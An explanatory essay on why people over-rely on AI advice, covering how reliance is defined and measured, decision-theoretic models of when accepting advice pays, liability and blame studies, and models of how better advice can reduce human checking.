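# Over-reliance on AI advice: why people stop checking, and what they gain and lose by it

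## What counts as relying too much on AI advice

Over-reliance on AI advice means accepting an AI system's recommendation when one's own judgement, or a check worth the effort, would have served better. "AI advice" covers any recommendation, prediction or answer that a person is free to accept or reject, such as a suggested diagnosis, a score for a defendant's risk of re-arrest, or a chatbot's answer to a tax question. Aviation researchers first described the tendency in people who worked with automated systems, and psychologists, physicians, computer scientists and management scholars have since studied it. It is hard to say what counts as over-reliance, largely because accepting advice unchecked is often sensible. People want advice in large part to save effort, and they also lose out when they refuse good advice.

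A radiologist may accept a wrong suggestion from a new AI product after its first ten were correct. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues put 27 radiologists in roughly this position. The radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from a simulated AI system that they believed was real. The suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

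The radiologist got this image wrong when she accepted the suggestion, and in a clinic the error might have harmed a patient, but accepting was not necessarily a mistake. The suggestions were right on 38 of the 50 images, so a reader who accepted every one would have scored 76%. If she would have scored 65% alone and could not tell the bad suggestions from the good, accepting was the better policy, even though it gave the wrong answer on this image. If she would have scored 90% alone, or if the image plainly contradicted the suggestion, she should have relied on her own reading. We can't tell which case applies from the percentages above, because they compare readers given right suggestions with the same readers given wrong ones, and neither figure measures how they would have scored with no suggestion.

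People can also accept AI advice carelessly without causing harm. Ha and Kelley (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a 69-year-old man with a broken hip, clots in the veins of both legs and a serious bleed, whose doctors had to decide when to thin his blood again. The orthopaedic surgeons asked ChatGPT four general questions, including one about the risk of a clot reaching the lungs in a patient "already on anticoagulation". They did not mention that he was on a low, preventive dose. ChatGPT gave figures for patients on full treatment, and the surgeons concluded that he should continue as he was and needed no filter (a device in the body's largest vein that catches clots). Consultants in internal medicine noticed that the figures did not match his dose. They also decided against a filter for the time being, but for different reasons, and moved him to a full dose after the bleeding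 settled, which he tolerated. The patient came to no harm, but the surgeons had still been careless, because they could easily have checked his current dose and included it in the question. When Ha and Kelley later did include it, ChatGPT gave a more guarded answer without the reassuring percentages.

### Reliance, trust and effort

Reliance means letting the advice determine the decision, whatever one feels about the system. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. People can rely on a system without trusting it, or trust it without relying on it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on AI because they want to save time or reduce their workload, so a tired analyst may follow a system she thinks is mediocre. A questionnaire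 about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

Under-reliance, the opposite failure to over-reliance, means rejecting or discounting advice that would have improved the decision. One cause is algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs better.

Disengagement means putting less effort into a decision once advice is available, by spending less time, looking up less information or making fewer checks. It is different from over-reliance, as two invented cases show. A radiologist spends ten minutes on a scan, measures the lesion, compares it with last year's images and reaches the correct reading, but then abandons it because of a wrong AI suggestion. She over-relied without disengaging. A tourist points a phone at a menu, reads the translation and orders. He disengaged completely, and he was right to, because the translation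 is nearly always good enough and a mistake would only get him a dish he didn't want. Whether disengagement is also over-reliance depends on the quality of the advice, what the person could have found by checking, and how much time and effort checking would have taken.

Two older terms come from research on automated machinery. Automation bias means following an automated aid into an error, or missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* gives the usual names for these, commission errors and omission errors respectively. Because automation bias covers only errors, it leaves out people who accept advice carelessly but avoid a mistake, as the surgeons did. Automation complacency, which early experiments studied in people supervising machines, means monitoring a system less closely than its failures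 warrant. It is closer to disengagement, but the term also judges the monitoring to be inadequate.

### How studies measure reliance and effort

Most experiments borrow a design called the judge-advisor system from research on human advice. The participant answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental papers that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, and 20 of them used a sequence like this. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) explains that without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether the advice influenced a matching final answer or the participant agreed with it from the start.

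A person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the person's final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis found three conflicting ways of labelling these combinations.

| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
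| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
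| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view is based only on the advice and the final decision. A person therefore counts as over-reliant even if she had made the same mistake before seeing the wrong advice, which may have changed nothing. The appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, excludes cases where the first judgement and the advice are both right or both wrong. The dominance view concerns whether the technology pulled the decision in a good or bad direction, and it confusingly applies the word "over-reliance" even to someone whom the advice saved from an error. Ten of the 22 papers took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

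Researchers compute several rates from these rows. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the advice when she began wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her answer when she began right and the advice was wrong. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance the person moves divided by the distance between her first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses 100, hears 160 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right, remains the most common measure and is used in 16 of the 22 papers. When a person decides with AI advice, this share is called joint accuracy,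 and it doesn't by itself show how she reached her decisions.

Effort has to be measured in other ways. Researchers can time each decision, count how often people open a source or ask a follow-up question, or plant errors and see who finds them. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend such records of checking (examining advice for errors without solving the whole problem from the start) alongside the usual rates. All these measures are indirect. A long decision may mean careful checking or slow reading of a long explanation, and a quick one may come from an expert who saw the answer at once. Disengagement is a fall in effort, so measuring it also requires a comparison with people who had no advice. The judge-advisor design records reliance rather well, but it makes participants do the work before they see the advice, which removes most of the opportunity to disengage.

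### The same answers under different measures

Suppose a person judges 100 scans as normal or abnormal. Without advice she is right on 70, and the AI is right on 80. Both are right on 60 scans and both are wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 30, of which the AI is right on 20 and she is right on 10. After seeing the advice, she switches her answer on 25 of these: 17 of the 20 where the AI is right, and 8 of the 10 where it is wrong. She keeps her answer where the two agreed, so her final score is 60 + 17 + 2 = 79.

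By the traditional measure, she relies far too much on the AI. It was wrong on 20 scans, and she ended up with its wrong answer on 18 of them, a rate of 90%. She rejected correct advice on only 3 of 80 scans. The natural recommendation would be to make her more sceptical.

Yet she would have scored 80 if she had accepted the advice every time. If the scans held no evidence of which disagreements she was right about, her best policy was to switch to the AI's answer in all 30. She switched in 25, so by that standard she relied on the AI slightly too little.

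Now suppose she could see that some of the scans were blurred. The AI was right in 18 of the 20 disagreements over clear scans and in 2 of the 10 over blurred ones. Her best policy is then to accept the advice on clear scans and keep her own answer on blurred ones, for a score of 60 + 18 + 8 = 86. That policy accepts advice in 20 of the 30 disagreements. She accepted it in 25, so she now counts as relying too much, even though none of her answers has changed.

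### Comparing people with the best use of what they knew

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, noticed a contradiction in published experiments. People with AI advice often did worse than the AI alone, which suggests they relied on it too little, but analyses of the same experiments traced the lost accuracy to wrong advice that people had accepted. They propose judging a person's policy for using advice against the information she had, rather than judging each acceptance by its outcome.

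One definition of the reliance level is the probability that a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from her own first judgement. The appropriate level is that of an imagined rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first judgement and the AI's recommendation, knows how likely the judgement and the recommendation each are to be right in cases of that kind, and chooses between them. A person over-relies on the AI if her reliance level is above this benchmark and under-relies if it is below.

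Four scores follow. The baseline, $R_0$, is the better of always following the AI and always following the person: 80 in the example. The benchmark, $R$, is what the rational decision-maker earns with all the information, 86. $B$ is what the real person earned, 79. The fourth, $R_m$, is what the rational decision-maker would earn if she had to accept advice exactly as often as the real person did. With 25 acceptances to spend, she would use 20 on the clear scans and the other 5 on blurred ones, and would score 60 + 18 + 1 + 4 = 83 on average. The shortfall then splits in two:

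$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{R - R_0}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - B}{R - R_0}.$$

Reliance loss is the payoff lost by accepting advice too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the payoff lost by failing to tell good advice from bad and so accepting it in the wrong cases. In the example they are 3/6 and 4/6, which add up to more than one because the person did worse than the baseline. Measuring in payoffs matters because if the AI and the person were equally likely to be right in every disagreement, any reliance level would earn the same payoff. A large gap between her level and the "appropriate" one would then be no cause for concern.

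Guo and colleagues applied this to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original paper had suggested that explanations of the advice did not help because people over-relied on it. Participants did accept advice more often than was ideal, but the reliance loss was very small, and nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss. If that is right, general warnings to trust the AI less would have achieved little, and participants needed help seeing which answers to doubt. In a second experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that always accepting its advice would have beaten their results in almost every condition, and human judgement could have added very little. In a third, on predicting re-arrest,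 people who had to commit to a judgement before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss.

I'd treat the direction of these results as firmer than their size.

The main estimates treat the observed answers as a complete description of the task. Since almost every question or review is unique, the rational decision-maker in effect knows which of the AI's answers are wrong. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this gives an upper bound on the benchmark. It also enlarges the discrimination loss. They got a lower bound by repeating the analysis with similar cases grouped together, and report that their conclusions held. The framework also assumes a choice between two answers, so it does not fit estimates that people can average.

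A deeper limit is that the framework leaves out effort. Its rational decision-maker examines everything effortlessly and, in the example, notices every blurred scan. A real person who skips checking for blur to save time will show a discrimination loss even when the check was not worth the effort. The framework can therefore measure what she lost by skipping it, but not whether she was right to skip it. Judging that requires putting a value on effort, as the formula for accepting advice does.

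### Current practice

The review by Raees and Papangelis shows that the evidence behind these measures is still narrow. Twenty of the 22 papers recruited lay people or crowd workers, often for tasks in which they had no expertise and little at stake. Seven used a simulated AI. Thirteen measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance, so the literature is more likely to detect over-reliance. Most papers treated each decision as a one-off, although people presumably learn from a system's record as they use it.

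These measures are harder to apply to chatbots. Over a dozen turns, a person may accept a chatbot's framing, reject two of its facts and rewrite its conclusion, so there is no single moment at which she switched to its advice. Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking how much of the output survives into the final text, and how this changes over the conversation. For personal or moral advice, where there may be no correct answer to score against, they suggest that a person over-relies if she relies on the system and does not achieve the outcome she wanted. This definition has the same problem as the mammogram example, because it judges reliance by its results. The radiologist would have over-relied however good her policy was, while the surgeons would have relied appropriately because their patient recovered well enough to take the full dose. Ibrahim and colleagues also ask for records of checking,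 which would at least have shown the surgeons' failure to check.

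## Theory of the single decision: when accepting advice pays

Guo and colleagues' framework leaves out effort. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) includes effort in a simple model in which a person either accepts the AI's recommendation unchanged or ignores it and solves the problem herself. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) used this model to argue that people can rely on AI too much without reasoning badly.

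### The acceptance condition

Suppose a doctor has a scan to read and an AI system has suggested a diagnosis. The advice is right with probability $P_{AI}$, and she is right with probability $P_H$ if she reads the scan herself. She gets a reward γ for a right diagnosis and a penalty β for a wrong one. Both can include pay, reputation and her own satisfaction or regret. Reading the scan also takes time and mental work, which counts as a loss of λ whether or not she is right. Accepting the advice takes no effort.

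| | Final diagnosis right | Final diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the advice | γ | −β |
| Solve it herself | γ − λ | −β − λ |

Her expected payoff from each action is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

$$\text{accept: } P_{AI}\gamma - (1-P_{AI})\beta = P_{AI}(\gamma+\beta) - \beta$$

$$\text{solve: } P_H(\gamma-\lambda) + (1-P_H)(-\beta-\lambda) = P_H(\gamma+\beta) - \beta - \lambda$$

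She accepts when the first is at least as large as the second. The −β appears in both and cancels, and dividing by γ + β leaves

$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}.$$

The sum γ + β represents the stakes of the decision, because a doctor who corrects a wrong answer gains the reward and avoids the penalty. The fraction is how much accuracy she is willing to give up to avoid the work.

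Let γ = 10, β = 30, λ = 4 and $P_H$ = 0.85, with all but $P_H$ in points. The stakes are 40 and the fraction is 4/40 = 0.10, so she accepts any advice that is at least 75% likely to be right. If the advice is 80% likely to be right, accepting it earns her 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 30 = 2 points on average. Reading the scan herself earns 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 30 = 4 points on average, minus 4 for effort, for a net of 0. By accepting, she gives up 2 points of expected value before effort but saves 4 points of effort.

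She has made no mistake. She knows both probabilities and that she is the better diagnostician, but the extra five percentage points aren't worth the work to her, so better information about the AI would not change her choice. Holstein and colleagues point out that the gap between $P_H$ and the point at which she starts accepting the AI's advice shrinks as the stakes grow and closes only when the effort is no burden to her. They expect it to be wide in medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where heavy caseloads make time scarce.

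They call all such acceptance over-reliance, which seems too broad. If the diagnosis affected only the doctor, she would be right to give up 2 points to save 4, just as the tourist was right not to study the menu. Holstein and colleagues partly concede this when they write that workers may legitimately prefer to save effort in low-stakes settings, even if they lose a little accuracy. The doctor's case differs because most of the harm from a wrong diagnosis falls on someone else.

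### Private stakes and full stakes

The 40 points in the example are the doctor's own stakes. Suppose the full stakes, including the patient's, are 400. If she accepts advice that is right 80% of the time when she would otherwise be right 85% of the time, she now loses an expected 0.05 × 400 = 20 points to save the same 4 points of effort. Given the full stakes, she should accept advice only if its probability of being right is at least 0.85 − 4/400 = 0.84.

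When the advice is worse than 0.75, reading the scan is best both for her and for everyone affected as a whole, and she reads it. When the advice is better than 0.84, accepting it is best for both, and she accepts. Between 0.75 and 0.84, she accepts even though reading the scan would be better overall. At 0.80, accepting gains her 2 points and loses the patient 18. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality, and a person can cause it even when she knows exactly how good the advice is and acts sensibly in her own interest.

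Effort and stakes affect the threshold only through their ratio. A hospital could raise the doctor's threshold from 0.75 to 0.84 by making her own stakes ten times larger or the scan ten times easier to read. Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus of λ/$P_H$ for each correct independent answer, which raises the threshold to $P_H$. That threshold is close to ideal when the full stakes are 400. When they are 40, the same bonus pays people to do 4 points of work for 2 points of benefit.

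The gap is hard to measure in any real profession. A conscientious doctor suffers when her patients do, so her private stakes may be much closer to 400 than they would be if she cared only about her pay. Private stakes can even exceed the full stakes, as when someone who fears a lawsuit over a trivial error works through cases that would be better left to the AI.

### Blame for being wrong against the advice

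A doctor may also fare worse after an error if an AI system had advised otherwise. Let δ be this extra penalty. If she solves the problem herself, she is wrong with probability 1 − $P_H$, so her expected payoff falls by (1 − $P_H$)δ and the condition becomes

$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda + (1-P_H)\delta}{\gamma+\beta}.$$

With δ = 20, the new term is 0.15 × 20 = 3, and she accepts advice at 0.85 − 7/40 = 0.675 or above. Even if she found the work effortless (λ = 0), blame would lower her threshold to 0.775.

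This formula counts every independent answer as a departure from the advice, but a doctor who reads the scan herself and reaches the same wrong answer as the AI has not gone against it. If there are only two possible diagnoses and her errors are unrelated to the AI's, she goes against the advice and is wrong with probability (1 − $P_H$)$P_{AI}$, and acceptance starts at an AI accuracy of about 0.70 instead of 0.675. If she and the AI tend to fail on the same scans, the effect of blame is smaller still.

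There is reasonable evidence that people do assign this kind of blame. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave US adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer whose physician consults an AI system about the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommends either the standard dose or one five times as large, the physician accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the patient always comes to harm. Each of the 1,356 participants in the analysis read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults. The average ratings look like this when sorted by the dose that the patient received:

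| Dose given | AI had recommended | Rating, 2020 | Rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 |

For either dose, participants judged the same harmful treatment less reasonable if the physician had given it against the AI's advice. The difference was 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 in 2023. It may have shrunk because attitudes to AI changed, or because the two teams recruited through different survey companies.

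A physician in the clinic faces a slightly different comparison, because she knows what the AI has recommended and has to choose the dose. If it recommends the standard dose, rejecting it means giving up the protection of both the AI and normal practice, and her rating falls by 1.90 points in the 2020 data and 0.71 in the 2023 data. If it recommends the nonstandard dose, she follows either the AI or normal practice whichever dose she chooses, and the ratings differ little. Tacconelli and colleagues found the same pattern among 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, who were included because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. So δ is probably large when the advice agrees with normal practice and close to zero when it doesn't.

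None of these ratings converts into a number of points for δ. The participants also knew that harm had occurred, whereas a physician's legal risk, as Tobia and colleagues stress, depends on the chance of harm as well as the chance of liability afterwards. In the formula, their experiment is therefore evidence about δ but not about 1 − $P_H$. A physician who is nearly certain that the advice is wrong faces little legal risk from rejecting it, because she will rarely make an error for which she could be held liable.

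Blame may depend on what jurors know about the AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. According to the researchers, missing something that the AI had found could be worse for the radiologist than missing it with no AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* summarises related work by the same team, in which mock jurors were less likely to find against a radiologist who had agreed with the AI, and were more lenient when they learned the AI's error rates. A hospital might therefore reduce δ by publishing how often its system is wrong.

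### Recommendations as reference points

People may be reluctant to overrule advice even when nobody will blame them for it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who combines the advice with her own knowledge. She counts as departing from the advice only if her final decision differs from it. The model does not include effort.

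The main example is a judge who must either release a defendant before trial or jail him. Jailing someone who would have behaved well causes a loss of $c_I$, and releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime or miss his court date causes a loss of $c_{II}$. If the judge puts the probability of a bad outcome at $p$, releasing the defendant has an expected loss of $p\,c_{II}$ and jailing him has an expected loss of $(1-p)c_I$. She should therefore release him when $p$ is at most $c_I/(c_I+c_{II})$. If the loss from a bad release is three times the loss from a needless jailing, she should release defendants whose risk is 25% or less.

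An algorithm now recommends release or jail. Its recommendation contains information, so the judge is right to revise $p$. In the model, though, the recommendation also becomes her reference point, the result against which she measures her own. McLaughlin and Spiess take this from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choices, in which people give a loss relative to the reference point more weight than an equal gain. Let $k$ be that extra weight (McLaughlin and Spiess call it λ, but λ stands for effort here).

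Suppose the algorithm recommends jail and the judge considers release. If the defendant behaves well, she does better than the recommendation by $c_I$. If he doesn't, she does worse by $c_{II}$, and she feels that loss $k$ times over. She releases him only if $p\,k\,c_{II}$ is no more than $(1-p)c_I$. The same reasoning applies in reverse when the algorithm recommends release, so the highest risk at which she releases someone is

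$$\frac{c_I}{c_I + k\,c_{II}} \text{ after advice to jail, and } \frac{k\,c_I}{k\,c_I + c_{II}} \text{ after advice to release.}$$

With $k$ = 2, the 25% limit falls to 14% after advice to jail and rises to 40% after advice to release. If she puts a defendant's risk at 20% after considering everything, including the recommendation, she ought to release him, but she jails him if the algorithm recommended jail. She ought to jail a defendant at 30%, but she releases him if the algorithm recommended release. In both cases her risk estimate already takes account of the information in the advice, and she then gives the advice more weight simply because it is the recommendation.

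Blame from an institution has the same effect on her limits, but it's likely to fall more heavily on one kind of mistake. Everyone can see when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but if she jails someone needlessly, nobody finds out how he would have behaved. Similarly, a doctor may get into trouble for missing a diagnosis but rarely for ordering an unnecessary test. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore expect people to find it harder to overrule an algorithm that recommends caution than one that recommends a risk.

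They prove that a stronger pull of this kind never makes people follow the advice less often and never improves their decisions by the designer's standards, provided the designer and the judge agree on how bad each of the two errors is in itself. The pull has no effect on a judge who is certain of the outcome, but it can have a very large effect in doubtful cases. In the extreme, people decide worse with advice than without it. For example, a judge might be right 85% of the time alone and receive advice from an algorithm that is right 60% of the time. If she dreads overruling it and is never quite certain, she will follow it every time, and her accuracy will drop to 60%.

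That result is about what can happen, and the damage may be modest when the advice is good. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the judge and the algorithm each see a different random number between 0 and 1, and release goes badly exactly when the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends jail if its own number is above one half. If a needless jailing counts as a loss of 1 and a bad release as a loss of 3, the judge's average loss per defendant is 0.375 without advice, 0.188 if she uses the recommendation perfectly, and 0.204 if she uses it with $k$ = 2. Loss aversion therefore wastes about 9% of the benefit of the advice.

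McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers let the algorithm answer "don't know" when it is unsure. If that answer does not itself sway the person, a designer can always find a policy that does at least as well as the person alone or the algorithm alone, whichever is better. They also note that a recommendation's influence may do good if the judge's own priorities differ from the designer's. A judge who worries too much about headlines might jail too many people, and a recommendation to release someone gives her some protection from blame if she follows it.

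### When people misjudge the AI or themselves

People don't know $P_{AI}$ or $P_H$. Bansal and colleagues assume that a person takes the AI's stated confidence as accurate and that her own accuracy is the same on every case. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that effort and personal accuracy are hard to observe and vary between people and tasks. The condition still describes her choice if it uses her own estimates of the probabilities, but if those estimates are wrong, the choice may be bad even for her.

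Only the difference between the two probabilities matters, so overrating the AI by ten percentage points has the same effect as underrating oneself by ten. In the original example, without blame, a doctor will accept advice that is right 65% of the time if she thinks it is right 75% of the time. She gives up 0.20 × 40 = 8 points to save 4, which is over-reliance by her private standard as well as the patient's. Small misjudgements near the threshold do her little harm. If the advice is right 74% of the time, accepting it leaves her only 0.4 points worse off than doing the work.

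Overconfidence has the opposite effect, and it may help the patient. A doctor who is right 85% of the time but thinks she is right 94% of the time has a threshold of 0.84 for accepting advice, which is the correct threshold given the full stakes. If she learned her true accuracy, her threshold would fall to 0.75 and her patients would be worse off, unless someone also changed her stakes or made the work easier.

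A general willingness to accept AI advice helps or hurts depending on whether the person or the AI is more accurate, as in the example of the radiologist and the mammograms. According to a model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), accepting more advice from a more accurate AI can help even people who are poor at spotting its errors. A warning to trust an AI less could therefore hurt its novice users and help its expert ones.

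People may also know the AI's average accuracy without knowing how it varies. Suppose a system is right on 90% of ordinary scans and 60% of unusual ones, and two thirds of scans are ordinary, so it is right on 80% overall. If the doctor knows only that figure, she accepts all the system's advice, because 0.80 is above her threshold of 0.75. On each unusual scan she then loses an average of 0.25 × 40 = 10 points to save 4. As with the blurred scans, she would do better to read the unusual ones herself if she could tell which they were.

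For this reason Bansal and colleagues argue that the most accurate AI is not always the best one to work with. When the system is unsure, the person solves the case herself, so the system's accuracy on those cases doesn't help. They retrained several models to do better on the cases where a person would accept their advice, which lowered their overall accuracy somewhat. The results were mixed. A simple model that predicted deaths in hospital lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy but improved from 0.694 to 0.760 on the measure they had trained it for, which gives credit for confidence in the right answer. On a second measure, which counted only whether the final decisions were right and how much effort they took, the model fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

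## Theory of effort: how better advice can reduce checking

So far the choice has been between accepting advice and solving the whole problem, but a doctor can often check a suggested diagnosis for much less effort, for example by comparing it with the patient's notes. Suppose that the stakes are 40 points as before (a reward of 10 and a penalty of 30), that a check costs her 1 point of effort, and that it finds and corrects 80% of errors without spoiling any right answers. Checking then pays as long as

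$$(1-P_{AI}) \times 0.8 \times 40 > 1,$$

which means as long as the advice is less than about 96.9% accurate.

| Accuracy of the advice | Does she check? | Joint accuracy | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 98% | 8.2 |
| 96% | Yes | 99.2% | 8.68 |
| 97% | No | 97% | 8.8 |
| 99% | No | 99% | 9.6 |

When the advice improves from 90% to 97%, final decisions get worse, because the doctor stops checking. Joint accuracy does not return to its earlier peak until the advice alone is about 99.4% accurate. Yet the doctor is better off with the 97% advice, because her extra errors lose her 0.4 points on average and she saves one point of effort.

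### Why the user still gains

Her gain doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. When advice improves, she can keep checking what she checked before and do at least as well, because there are fewer errors to miss. She changes what she checks only if that leaves her even better off. Better advice therefore cannot lower the expected payoff of a user who judges its reliability correctly, even when it lowers her accuracy.

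However, greater accuracy is not enough, because the argument holds only if the same check works at least as well on the new advice. Suppose a new system is right 95% of the time instead of 90%, but its remaining errors are subtle and her check now catches only half of them. She earns 8.0 points whether she checks or not, less than the 8.2 she earned with the old system.

With that qualification, better advice does harm only if someone else bears the loss, the user misjudges the odds, or the loss comes later.

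**Someone else bears the loss.** Suppose the full stakes are 400 points, of which the patient bears 360. When the advice improves from 90% to 97% accuracy, the rate of wrong diagnoses rises from 2% to 3%, so the patient loses 3.6 points on average while the doctor gains 0.6. If she counts the full stakes, she should keep checking until the advice is about 99.7% accurate.

An employer can be in the patient's position. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. In the paper's main illustration, she is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success adds 8 points to her payoff and 14 to her institution's, and failure subtracts 6 and 12. Her effort also lowers her payoff, and lowers the institution's by 30% as much. If doing the task herself takes 4 points of effort, she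 averages 0.5 points without the AI and the institution 6.3. If she is poor at finding errors, she hands the task to the AI and doesn't check, which raises her payoff to 3.1 and lowers the institution's to 4.9. If she can catch about half of the AI's errors with moderate effort, she checks, which raises the success rate to 79% and the institution's payoff to 8.1.

So the same system can make one employee more valuable and another less valuable, even though both act sensibly. Huang and colleagues also find that behaviour can change abruptly. A worker's payoff rises or falls in proportion to the share of work she hands over, so she hands over either everything or nothing, and a tiny improvement in the AI or in her own checking can make her switch. If the worker and the institution place the same values on success, failure and effort, the AI never makes the institution worse off.

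**The user misjudges the odds.** Suppose an update makes the advice 92% accurate instead of 90%, but also so fluent that the doctor believes it is 97% accurate. She stops checking, her accuracy falls from 98% to 92%, and her payoff falls from 8.2 to 6.8. Underestimating the advice does less harm, because an unnecessary check loses her at most 1 point, whereas skipping a worthwhile check loses her 2.2 points when the advice is 90% accurate and 5.4 when it is 80% accurate. A doctor who is unsure how good the advice is therefore has a reason to check, at least while a check takes only 1 point.

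**People who stop checking can lose skill over time.** Checking is also practice. After a few years without it, a doctor's checks may catch 50% of errors instead of 80%, and she may no longer be able to rely on her own judgment when the system is down. She may well not consider this when deciding whether to check today's scan.

### A recruiter who works only when in doubt

The checking example assumes that every piece of advice is equally likely to be right, but a user who can tell which cases are doubtful will save her effort for those. Dell'Acqua modelled such a user in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) and tested the model on professional recruiters.

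A recruiter must hire or reject a candidate, who is either good or poor. She earns 1 for a right decision and nothing for a wrong one. A machine gives the candidate a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and its precision is $a$. Among good candidates the scores have density $as^{a-1}$, and among poor ones $a(1-s)^{a-1}$. At $a = 1$ the scores are random, and as $a$ grows the good candidates' scores crowd towards 1 and the poor ones' towards 0. If a proportion $p$ of all candidates are good, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a candidate with score $s$ is good:

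$$P(\text{good} \mid s) = \frac{s^{a-1}p}{s^{a-1}p + (1-s)^{a-1}(1-p)}.$$

The recruiter can rely on this probability, or she can make an effort of size $C$, less than one half, and learn the right answer for certain. If she relies on the probability and the candidate is 95% likely to be good, she hires and has a 5% chance of being wrong. The effort is worthwhile only when her chance of being wrong is at least $C$, so she makes it when the probability is between $C$ and $1 - C$ and otherwise follows the machine.

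The table works through these formulas for a case in which half the candidates are good and $C$ = 0.1.

| Precision $a$ | Score alone is right | Share of cases she works on | Joint accuracy | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.900 |
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 99.0% | 0.910 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% | 0.944 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 10% | 99.3% | 0.984 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.3% | over 99.9% | 0.999 |

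Joint accuracy falls and then rises as the machine improves, which is Dell'Acqua's central result. She is always right with a useless machine, because she examines everyone, and with a perfect one, even though she examines nobody. With a machine in between, she sometimes follows advice that is wrong. Her payoff rises all the way down the table, as it must by the general argument. But an employer who pays for accuracy and ignores her effort would prefer the useless machine to the one that is right 87.5% of the time.

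This pattern depends on the recruiter being in doubt before she sees any score. Suppose only 5% of candidates are good. Without a machine she would reject everyone, since avoiding a 5% chance of error isn't worth an effort of 0.1, and she would be right 95% of the time. With a machine of precision 2, which picks out some candidates who might be good, she examines about one in eight, and joint accuracy rises to 97.7%. So in jobs such as screening for a rare disease, mediocre advice may increase effort by showing people where to look.

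### If effort doesn't guarantee the right answer

Dell'Acqua assumes, for simplicity, that a recruiter who makes the effort is always right. He says that if effort didn't guarantee the right answer, the curve would be shaped like a J instead of a U. Accuracy would still dip at first, but would end above its starting point.

The dip may also be very small. Suppose effort makes her right 85% of the time, with everything else as in the table. She now works only when the likelier answer is less than 75% likely. Joint accuracy is 85% with random scores, falls to 84.5% at precision 1.5, then rises to 86% at precision 2 and 92% at precision 3. The largest drop is half a percentage point, compared with 1.6 points when effort always works. Joint accuracy has recovered by the time the score alone is right 75% of the time, well below her own 85%. A large dip occurs only when people get nearly everything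 right when they try, like the doctor whose check removes four errors in five. Where human effort is much less reliable than that, an employer has little reason to fear that better advice will reduce joint accuracy in this way.

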